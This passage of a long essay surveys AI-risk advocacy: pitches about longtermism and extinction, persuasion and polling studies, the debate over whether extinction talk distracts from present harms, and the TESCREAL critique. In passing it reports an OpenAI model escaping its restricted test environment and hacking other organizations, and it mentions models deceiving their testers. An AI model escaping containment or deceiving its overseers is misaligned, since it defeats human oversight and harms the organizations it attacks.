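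Alexander also argued that longtermists and thoughtful people who care mainly about the present usually want the same work done. To show them disagreeing, he had to invent a case. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people alive, and poverty is a tenth as bad as death. Both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. A longtermist would choose to prevent the war, because it would also wipe out every later generation. Alexander doubted that real donors face such choices. But on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimates, donors do face them, because safety work does more good than bednets only if future people count.

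Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, made a similar proposal in *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* (2022), where "X-risk" means existential risk. Nanda worked on AI safety full-time, though he did not really consider himself a longtermist. He thought it was enough to convince people that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction in their lifetime, or that a pandemic has at least a 0.1% chance. A newcomer may stop listening at each further claim. Outside the movement, Slow Boring's *What's long-term about “longtermism”?* also argued that existential risk seems important even without appealing to any big philosophical ideas.

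MacAskill, whose book on longtermism was then coming out, replied to Alexander that advocates should promote their goals rather than the means to them. His example was that people told to eat less meat for their health may switch from beef to chicken, which is worse for animals because it takes many chickens to provide as much meat as one cow. He expected similar trouble if people heard only that AI might kill them. Some would realise how much they personally stood to gain from advanced AI, decide the risk was worth taking and try to speed up its development. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined out of fear would have no reason to move on to the next most important problem.

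Commenters on Nanda's post objected that his pitch did not address tractability, since not everyone in the field believes that most safety research lowers the risk. Someone who already campaigns against factory farming can also agree that extinction matters but see no reason to switch to AI safety. Nanda conceded that a movement built on his pitch might miss the next neglected problem, just as a movement devoted only to global poverty might never have taken up AI risk.

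His short version is enough for a voter deciding whether AI companies should have to test their models, because she only needs to believe that the danger is serious and that tests would help. A student choosing between AI safety and malaria research needs the rest of the argument, including the parts about future people, because her choice may depend on those parts.

MacAskill also doubted that existential risk was the more popular idea, but later tests suggested he was wrong. In 2024 Rethink Priorities showed about 1,200 British adults the names and descriptions of several causes and ideas. They liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and the reduction of global catastrophic risks best, and liked longtermism least by a wide margin. In a separate test with about 2,100 Americans, longtermism did poorly whether people saw the word, a description or both. Before publishing, the researchers invited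 bets on six of the comparisons, and the betting favoured the wrong answer in four of them.

People can respond to an argument even if they dislike its label. In *Longtermist Education Interventions Increase Concern for and Action to Protect Future Generations*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) had some participants read four pages of MacAskill's book and others watch ten minutes of one of his lectures, while a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. In the first study, with 1,033 people, a random lecture viewer would be more of a longtermist than a random member of the control group about 62% of the time, and a random book reader about 56% of the time. A figure of 50% would mean no effect. The lecture also raised support for laws to protect future people, but the book had no detectable effect on that support.

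In a second study, with 969 people, both the lecture and the book raised donations to the Long-Term Future Fund. Only one participant, chosen at random, would receive $10 to divide, so promising all of it cost each person about a cent on average.

### The 2023 statement and the 2025 book

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction left out the philosophy. It also didn't explain how AI might kill people, when this might happen or what governments should do. These omissions made it easy to sign. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) lists among its signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement contained no call to stop building more powerful models, and all three companies went on doing so. Critics of the short pitches had this sort of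 gap in mind.

Like Alexander's pitch, the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, is about the reader's own death. It also makes clear that nobody should build a superintelligent machine. But its claim is much stronger. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction can sign the 2023 statement but has to reject the book's title.

In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the statement. But Coleman and colleagues found that people can agree with such a claim and still rank extinction below most other issues.

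Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that both the statement and the book are wrong to lead with extinction, because reminders of death make people defensive. They note that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are weak evidence, though, because people can change their minds without looking anything up, and a warning from company heads may have mattered more to officials than to the public.

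Polls also don't settle whether the warnings worked. The EA Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) cites a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation as evidence that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach, who works for Seismic, and his colleagues describe that concern as steady at around 60%.

Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion and policy even though its subject was mass death. They attribute its effect to the fact that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombing of European cities. If they are right, people may take warnings about AI more seriously after seeing it do real damage.

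### Belief, concern and action

How advocates explain AI risk matters more now that they are addressing the general public. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the movement's donors spent the past decade trying to convince elite institutions, and some advocates now pay online creators to reach everyone else. To test a message, advocates have to decide what they want it to achieve.

*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* distinguishes persuasion, which changes what people believe, from framing, which changes how much weight they give to their beliefs. For example, telling a father that AI models have deceived their testers is persuasion, while reminding him that his daughter talks to a chatbot every night is framing. After a talk on AI, he may raise his estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 10% without worrying more, or he may start to worry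 about his daughter's chatbot without changing any of his estimates. He may also sign a petition for an unrelated reason, such as liking the volunteer.

A message that changes people's beliefs may not get them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to change the opinions and behaviour of 14,779 people. The chatbots raised the share who signed real petitions by as much as 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour. Leaflets and videos may work differently from chatbots, but advocates who want signatures should measure them directly rather than infer them from changes in attitude.

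### How far one message changes minds

Several tests have measured what happens to belief or concern after a single text or talk, and their results look very different.

In a pilot study for Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach*, 100 people in the United States each read one of four short texts on AI risk and then said whether it had changed their concern about catastrophe. This took three minutes on average. Twenty participants were Wilson's friends and family, and he recruited the other 80 through a paid online service.

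AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes a poll in which Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one argument, and then estimated it again.

Kestin and Soares ran their survey at a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard in March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed objections with Kestin for 35 minutes and then took questions. Of about 180 people in the audience, 89 answered the same survey questions before and after.

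| Test | Measure | Up | Same | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | People's own account of how their concern changed | 79% | 19% | 2% |
| Kestin and Soares | Estimated risk before and after | 33% | 61% | 7% |
| AI Impacts | Estimated risk before and after | 20% | 65% | 15% |

Wilson's 79% is so much higher partly because he asked people how their own concern had changed. Someone who has just read a warning can guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and people may not remember how worried they were three minutes earlier. Wilson also offered three answers for more concern and only one for less, and he had no comparison group that read something unrelated.

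He also misread a statistic called Cohen's f. He cites it as evidence that the texts had a moderate effect on concern, but it measures how much the results differed between the four texts, and those differences could easily be due to chance.

AI Impacts' poll shows why a comparison group matters. One of its eleven arguments was a dummy claiming only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. The dummy did better than two of the real arguments at raising people's estimates of the danger, and people found it the third most compelling. The real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3%. With around 45 people per argument, the poll was too small to rank the arguments reliably, and AI Impacts calls it "small and scrappy".

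An earlier round of the same project presented each argument with counterarguments, and its results were more discouraging for advocates. Of the 40 people who took part, 21 lowered their estimates and only 7 raised them. The sample was small, but the test was realistic in that most people who hear about AI risk in ordinary life will hear the other side too.

The Harvard audience was unusually worried about AI even before Soares spoke. About 93% agreed with the 2023 statement, compared with roughly 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The median audience member put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, whereas the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey said 5%. People who choose to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are probably more receptive to its argument than most.

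Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who were unimpressed were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the remaining answers exaggerate the effect. The average rose by only about six points. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from broad ranges, so a small shift in answers could have moved it that far. The results may also understate the effect, because people who start out worried have less room to become more so.

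The talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. These groups are tiny, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, but the results fit the idea that people who already know a lot are harder to persuade.

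An older experiment by Alexander, reported in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, comes closer to a fair measurement. He assigned about 3,000 readers of his blog to one of five essays according to the last digit of their birth date. Four essays were about AI risk, and the fifth, a placebo, was about whether we live in a simulation. Readers' concern about AI rose by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and two-thirds of the effect remained a month later. The effects of the four AI essays did not differ significantly.

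His readers were not typical, since 60% already knew the subject fairly well and most presumably liked his writing. Still, the placebo and the follow-up make this better evidence than the 79% figure. A good essay probably makes people slightly more worried, and the choice of essay probably makes little difference.

### What people say they would act on

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. A theme scored zero if people picked its messages as most compelling about as often as least compelling.

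Jobs came first and children second, and the three messages about children did about equally well. Existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their summary that it was the worst theme in every demographic group, but their detailed results place it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, so messages about catastrophe may do badly mainly when people cannot picture it.

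This method forces people to choose, so they can't praise every message, but it shows only which messages they prefer to the others. Any of the 18 messages could rank first without making people more likely to contact their representative, or rank last despite doing so, and participants didn't have to contact anyone. In focus groups, people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected the subject with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

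The list of themes also left out the environment, which came first in a British trial by Social Change Lab. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that the trial randomised 3,467 adults, with a plan published in advance, and measured how willing they were to act on various harms from AI. On an index of willingness, not the percentage of people who would act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of action than a ranking, although the overall figure doesn't show which harm persuaded them.

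The forum post argues that the same pattern appears outside the laboratory. About 300 people came to a London protest in February 2026 by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because signing a petition takes a minute and a march takes most of a day. But the people in Pennsylvania were also opposing a specific project, which they succeeded in stopping.

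Advocates can still include catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which people used dials to register their reactions to a script. The most successful script began with present problems, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved to emerging problems, then to future catastrophes, and ended with proposals for regulation.

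In July the script cited Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to support its warnings of catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Expert opinion did worst of all the arguments in the AI Impacts poll. A commenter there suggested that the text reassured some participants because it said experts put the chance of extinction at around 5%, while participants' own estimates had averaged 24% at the start.

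In August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a recent event in which an OpenAI model escaped its restricted test environment and hacked other organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of this, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that warnings of catastrophe then stopped sounding like scaremongering. Trippenbach and colleagues' explanation of *The Day After* would predict this.

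However, the August script also differed in other ways. It admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Engagious doesn't report the number of participants and had no control group. The event may account for most of the script's success, but the focus groups can't show how much it contributed, or whether another order would have worked as well.

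### Whether it is honest to lead with jobs

Trippenbach and colleagues want worries about work and children to create demand for laws that also reduce the gravest risks. Their recommendation comes close to having campaigners who fear extinction most talk to people about jobs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* is blunter: "You don't need epistemically aligned allies to create strategically useful ones."

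There is a good case for the campaigner who begins with jobs. AI may well put people out of work, so she isn't lying. Everyone who speaks in public has to choose what to mention first, and a doctor who wants a patient to stop smoking may start with the price of cigarettes. Voters are also entitled to their own reasons for supporting a law, and a parent may want the same one as someone who fears extinction. In the first round of Engagious' focus groups, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

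But the patient knows that the doctor cares about his lungs. If a campaigner comes to the door and talks about jobs, people will think she wants to protect jobs and that they are agreeing to help with that. Paying for retraining would help workers but do nothing about extinction, while limiting the training of very powerful models might reduce the risk of extinction but save few jobs this year. When the two aims conflict, the campaigner will choose the one she cares about most, and her allies will discover that they misunderstood her. MacAskill's warning about promoting means rather than goals applies here, with the added problem that the listener never learned what the goal was.

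A speaker can test her own honesty by imagining that the listener learns her main worry that evening. Would he want his signature back?

A mother who signed a petition for safety tests on children's chatbots probably would not feel cheated if the campaigner worried more about extinction, because the tests would still protect her children. A warehouse worker might feel cheated if a talk about layoffs led him to sign a petition for a "kill switch" law. Such a law would let companies turn off an AI system in an emergency, which might be an excellent idea but wouldn't save his job.

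The same test applies to longtermists who follow Alexander's advice to talk about the listener's own death. Most people who sign a petition against extinction would hardly mind that the speaker also cares about people born in a thousand years. But a sick man who hopes AI will find a cure might mind if the petition calls for a long delay, because he could die waiting for the sake of those later people.

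The remedy is for campaigners to mention their main worry before asking for anything, even if they start with layoffs. Engagious' script moved from jobs to catastrophe and only then to regulation, and even conservatives who distrusted government grudgingly accepted some rules.

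## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Some critics would prefer campaigners not to mention extinction at all, because they think it draws attention from the harms AI causes now. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender's Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through software that manages workers. People who study such harms often work in AI ethics, a field concerned with fairness, accountability and the effects of systems already in use.

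Critics say that talk of extinction makes the public worry less about present harms, takes money and researchers away from work on them, or pushes them out of law and policy. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, makes the claim about attention. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, makes the claim about money, and Hanna and Bender make the one about law and policy. Each claim could be true without the others. An experiment can show whether headlines change people's worries, but not where a foundation would otherwise have sent its grants.

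### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best test of the claim about public concern. The two political scientists ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through the online platform Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

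Three groups of participants each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms and a third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

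The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings of present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they adjusted the P values to allow for flukes. A value below 0.05 is the usual standard for a real effect.

| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
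| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability of causing them | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Only the first change, an increase, meets the standard. The single decrease narrowly misses it, and the larger June experiment did not reproduce that decrease. The unadjusted P values for June suggest that a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales is unlikely. The same headlines did raise people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both February and June.

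In June, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and that the present harms were more likely. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, points out that this doesn't mean they were less concerned about catastrophe, since biased algorithms already exist and extinction is only a possibility. More surprisingly, people rated the impact of both kinds of risk about the same.

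The experiments used five headlines, which are a poor substitute for years of news. A newspaper that runs a story on rogue AI may run one fewer on wage theft, so its readers don't learn of a harm that might have worried them. The experiments could not detect this, because the researchers named present harms when asking people to rate them. Ratings also let people give every risk the top score. Hoes and Gilardi collected some rankings too, but they judged the distraction claim by the ratings. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems, which is more cautious than the article's title.

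Still, the result fits the Pulse survey, in which Americans who worried about one kind of AI risk tended to worry about the other. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used to make the distraction argument, called the study a good opportunity to admit he had been wrong. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for other reasons.

### Money and researchers

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, accepts that the experiments are evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms. It adds that the experiments do not show whether such talk diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

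Gebru wrote in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022) that "research priorities follow the funding". One of her examples was a safety workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, which advertised $100,000 in best-paper awards with sponsorship from the FTX Future Fund. She had never seen such a sum in any academic discipline. Funding influences what people study, as Open Philanthropy's call for benchmark proposals suggests. But money for AI safety comes at the expense of work on bias or labour only if donors would otherwise have funded that work.

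Most EA donors who fund AI safety probably would not have funded work on AI's present harms instead. They chose AI safety over malaria nets, farm animals and pandemic preparedness, and people who rank causes by the number of lives at stake seldom put algorithmic bias near the top. The claim that AI safety takes money from work on present harms is more plausible for funders that support both. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme, for example, covers human control over AI models and AI's effects on young people, so a larger share for one leaves less for the other.

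The main funders of AI ethics kept funding it when extinction was in the news. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR, the institute Gebru runs, $1 million over three years. In August 2023, three months after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Ford gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, raising the annual amount from about $330,000 to $550,000. That November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. However, foundations plan grants months ahead, and all this happened before AI safety funding grew to its present size.

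Researchers are easier to divert from present harms than donors are. A computer science student who cares about both fairness and rogue AI may join whichever field offers a stipend and a mentor, and AI safety now offers far more stipends and mentors than it did a few years ago.

So far, published research shows no sign that safety has crowded out ethics. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They counted 2,874 on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 on both. The actual balance may lean more towards safety, because two of the conferences specialise in ethics and the count leaves out preprints, where much safety work first appears.

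Many of the safety papers probably have nothing to do with extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers for *AI Safety for Everyone* and sorted the risks in them into eight types. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred picture that a system misreads. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included work on whether an AI system would let people correct it, which is much closer to the fear of losing control. But their search terms included "robust", which favours papers on ordinary reliability, and they left out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people often discuss extinction.

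Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations among AI safety and ethics researchers were between people in the same field. Only 17% of safety–ethics pairs could be linked in five steps from co-author to co-author, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the field labels at random. They also call these links fragile, because the best-connected 1% of researchers lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields. That figure was still 53% with random labels, so most of the fragility seems to come from how scientists collaborate in general. About half of the researchers with two or more papers had done some work on both subjects.

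The separation and the paper counts don't show what safety researchers would have done without safety funding. Some might have studied bias, and others might have worked on chatbots at a technology company.

### Law and policy

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put together a version of the distraction argument from what critics had written in the media:

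1. Talk of existential risk brings hype and investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, lets companies turn the discussion to the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that does not exist yet.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI does today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

They think little evidence supports the first premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than fear of extinction. Executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy, usually by playing down the risks. On the second premise, attention to one danger can bring attention to others. Uuk is not a neutral judge, because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

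Critics reply that AI companies flood the debate with possible future risks. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, contrasts this strategy with that of cigarette makers, who answered the evidence against them by asking for more research. Bender made a similar point to the BBC, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She said the companies are telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental damage and exploited workers.

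Swoboda and colleagues consider this strategy unlikely, because companies that frighten politicians risk being regulated. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about danger probably wouldn't do that. But it might want people to talk about distant dangers rather than specific problems with its own products, so the whistleblowers' complaint doesn't rule the strategy out.

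Whatever companies intend, talk of extinction does not seem to have stopped policymakers from addressing present harms. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, and it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

Britain's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park two days later and fits the critics' account much better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with dangers related to catastrophe. The fourth covered all of democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution to others.

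AI companies depend on contractors around the world to label data and filter out disturbing material, in what Hanna and Bender call a global race to the bottom in pay and conditions. No single government can stop this race. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich countries, in their fear of extinction, overlook people in poorer ones, and gives the example of misinformation in Kenya, which was already a problem before chatbots. It also reports that a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though the committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

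In a speech on the summit's first day, Vice President Kamala Harris called for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and vulnerable groups. Brian Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, objected that even this speech tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". But the word "safe" can also include present harms. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, notes that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had a principle of "safe and effective systems" that covered discrimination and bias.

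In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. Concern about catastrophe did not stop him from acting on present harms, though legislators still spent time on the bill he vetoed.

Talk of extinction is most likely to draw attention from present harms where time is short, as at a summit or in the last weeks of a legislative session. A summit with four roundtables has to leave topics out, but an executive order can be lengthened to cover more. Nobody knows how strong the rules on present harms would have been if extinction had never come up. But Narayanan thinks the two camps have often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, despite their reluctance to work together.

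### The reverse charge

Some people who fear extinction believe that attention to present harms distracts from it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* blames AI ethics for making "safety" a toxic word to the Trump administration and many in Congress, so that officials who might take extinction seriously won't listen. This is one writer's impression of Washington. A commenter on the piece adds that although Hoes and Gilardi conclude that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias, reading about bias might still make them care less about extinction.

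The same commenter argues that halting the development of more powerful AI would also give people time to deal with bias and unemployment, whereas people who think bias is the real problem may be happy for companies to continue once they have fixed it. This is a fair point about future systems, but a halt would not help a man jailed because existing facial recognition software misidentified him.

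Some critics go further and say that work on human failings makes separate research on rogue AI largely unnecessary. They argue that AI can destroy humanity only if people build it carelessly, use it maliciously or regulate it badly, and that there are already good reasons to prevent all three. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people need to study how a catastrophe might happen to know which kinds of carelessness would be fatal. People have also usually learned to handle other technologies by making mistakes, but they may get only one chance with a superintelligent system.

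*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) proposes that the field count all work against harm from AI as safety, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy, and judge each effort on its merits. This would end some pointless quarrels over labels, but the two camps disagree most about the merits. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance this century will think it deserves more attention even if present harms get a little less, while someone who considers it a fantasy will think any attention to it is wasted, even if none is taken from present harms.

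People who focus on extinction and people who focus on present harms can still support some of the same rules. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), Gebru, Bender and colleagues accused the letter of ignoring exploited workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, but agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarks that identify AI-generated images and text.

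Gebru and colleagues also want companies to disclose their training data and the design of their models, and to be held accountable for what their products do. An auditor looking for racial bias could use the same documents as one looking for knowledge of biological weapons, and a company liable for both kinds of damage would have reason to check for both. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that a model passes only if it resists attempts to get round its safeguards and treats different groups fairly. They also suggest that auditors investigate why a system discriminates by using the tools safety researchers have developed for looking inside models.

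Other measures help with only one of the problems. Swoboda and colleagues point out that removing bias and abuse from training data may do little to stop a capable system from pursuing its own goals. A driver whose pay an app has wrongly cut needs a labour inspector, but labour inspection does nothing to reduce the risk from a superintelligence.

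## Charges of elitism, inherited ideology and cult-like behaviour

Some critics who think AI safety neglects present harms also distrust the people who work on it. They argue that effective altruists inherited their ideas from eugenics, are too privileged to judge which risks matter, or have formed a cult. Evidence for one charge is not evidence for the others, because a privileged group can have harmless ideas and a cult can have poor members.

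### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and Torres made the charge about eugenics in a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*. They asked why companies want to build AGI and traced the goal to seven overlapping ideologies whose initials spell TESCREAL. Torres, a philosopher, had belonged to the longtermist community for years before turning against it.

| Ideology | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves radically |
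| Extropianism | Humanity should settle space and become many kinds of "posthuman" minds |
| Singularitarianism | AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence |
| Cosmism | Humanity should colonise space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide much better |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reasoning to do the most good |
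| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

Set out as premises, the thesis is:

1. Many of the same people lead, fund or belong to several of these ideologies.
2. Through transhumanism, the ideologies descend from eugenics.
3. They share an aim, which is to create superior beings and a utopia with the help of AGI.
4. Movements with these roots and this aim keep the prejudices of eugenics and accept harm to people alive now.
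5. So the whole bundle is dangerous, effective altruism included.

The first premise holds for prominent figures. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of an event with both authors, Torres gives the example of Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement of the 1990s, expects a singularity and helped found longtermism. Bostrom's Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. But his career doesn't show what a nurse who donates bednets believes. Globaia's summary of the paper includes the caveat that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views.

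The link between transhumanism and eugenics is also well documented. Early eugenicists wanted people with traits they valued to have more children and everyone else to have fewer. One of them, the biologist Julian Huxley, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. Torres describes a second wave of eugenics, which would use genetic engineering and other technologies to change people directly.

Effective altruism, however, has more than one intellectual source. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who have both called themselves transhumanists, were largely responsible for its concern with AI. Its concern with poverty came through Singer and the charity evaluators, whose comparisons of interventions such as bednets and vaccines did not rely on ideas about posthuman beings.

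The premise about shared aims is the weakest, and Gebru and Torres themselves conceded much of the case against it. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that the "REAL" half of the acronym (rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism) does not have to be transhumanist, although longtermists seemed to her very much like transhumanists. She saw maximising some kind of utility as the common thread. Torres replied that people can be effective altruists, or even longtermists, without being utilitarians. If an effective altruist can reject both transhumanism and utilitarianism, it is hard to name an aim that the whole bundle shares. Longtermism doesn't unite effective altruists either. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported that the effective altruists surveyed seemed lukewarm about it.

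In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan defends the movement but grants that the label explains something. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay it have blood on their hands. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that our descendants should spread to the stars. An outsider would notice these shared assumptions, just as a medieval peasant would notice that Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections. Brennan objects that Torres treats these background assumptions as a creed that everyone in the conversation accepts.

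Torres warns of danger, asking what could be off limits to people who believe they are protecting a future paradise. Brennan answers that effective altruists discuss alarming thought experiments, as many moral philosophers do, but rarely act on them. They speak of "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion, though few can say what principle they use to decide when to refuse. Brennan also argues that concern for future people is ordinary, since it is a large part of the case for limiting climate change.

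Bankman-Fried is the obvious counterexample. Brennan says that effective altruists all condemned his fraud, but their condemnation doesn't show whether their ideas had helped him justify it beforehand.

Brennan's reply is mostly about fanaticism, so it does little to answer the charge of prejudice. Torres says leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, known for his writing on race and IQ, and points out that Singer co-wrote a 1980s book defending infanticide for some disabled babies. This is better evidence than ancestry because it concerns what people in or near the movement have written. It would be stronger if someone had measured how many members agree with them.

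### Where an idea came from and whether it is true

Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical concept of correlation. Researchers now use correlation to show that algorithms discriminate against Black people, and Galton's motives don't make their results false. Similarly, whether a machine can escape human control doesn't depend on who first worried about it or why.

An idea's origins matter more when people have to take it partly on trust. Nobody can look up the probability of an AI catastrophe, so estimates depend on the judgement of the people who make them. Their backgrounds can suggest which errors to look for, but can't show that the estimates contain any.

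The paper also contains an argument that does not depend on eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) explains Gebru and Torres's view that a system meant to do everything cannot be safe, because nobody can design suitable tests for it. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays on X-rays, but they cannot list every task that people might give an AGI. Someone who fears extinction could fully accept this argument. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems with defined tasks instead, and many effective altruists would be relieved if companies did so.

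In *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, Torres (2026) announces plans for an "anti-TESCREAL institute" and hopes that young progressives entering Congress after the midterm elections will listen to it.

### Race in AI safety research

*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, builds on the TESCREAL thesis and the work of the theorist Sylvia Wynter. Wynter argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as if he represented all of humanity. Silva and Oduro ask whether people in AI safety do the same when they decide which harms are catastrophes and which are merely "bias".

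Silva had language models sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified 2,182 as safety papers and 4,226 as ethics papers. Safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers, and overtook ethics papers in 2025. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. About 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

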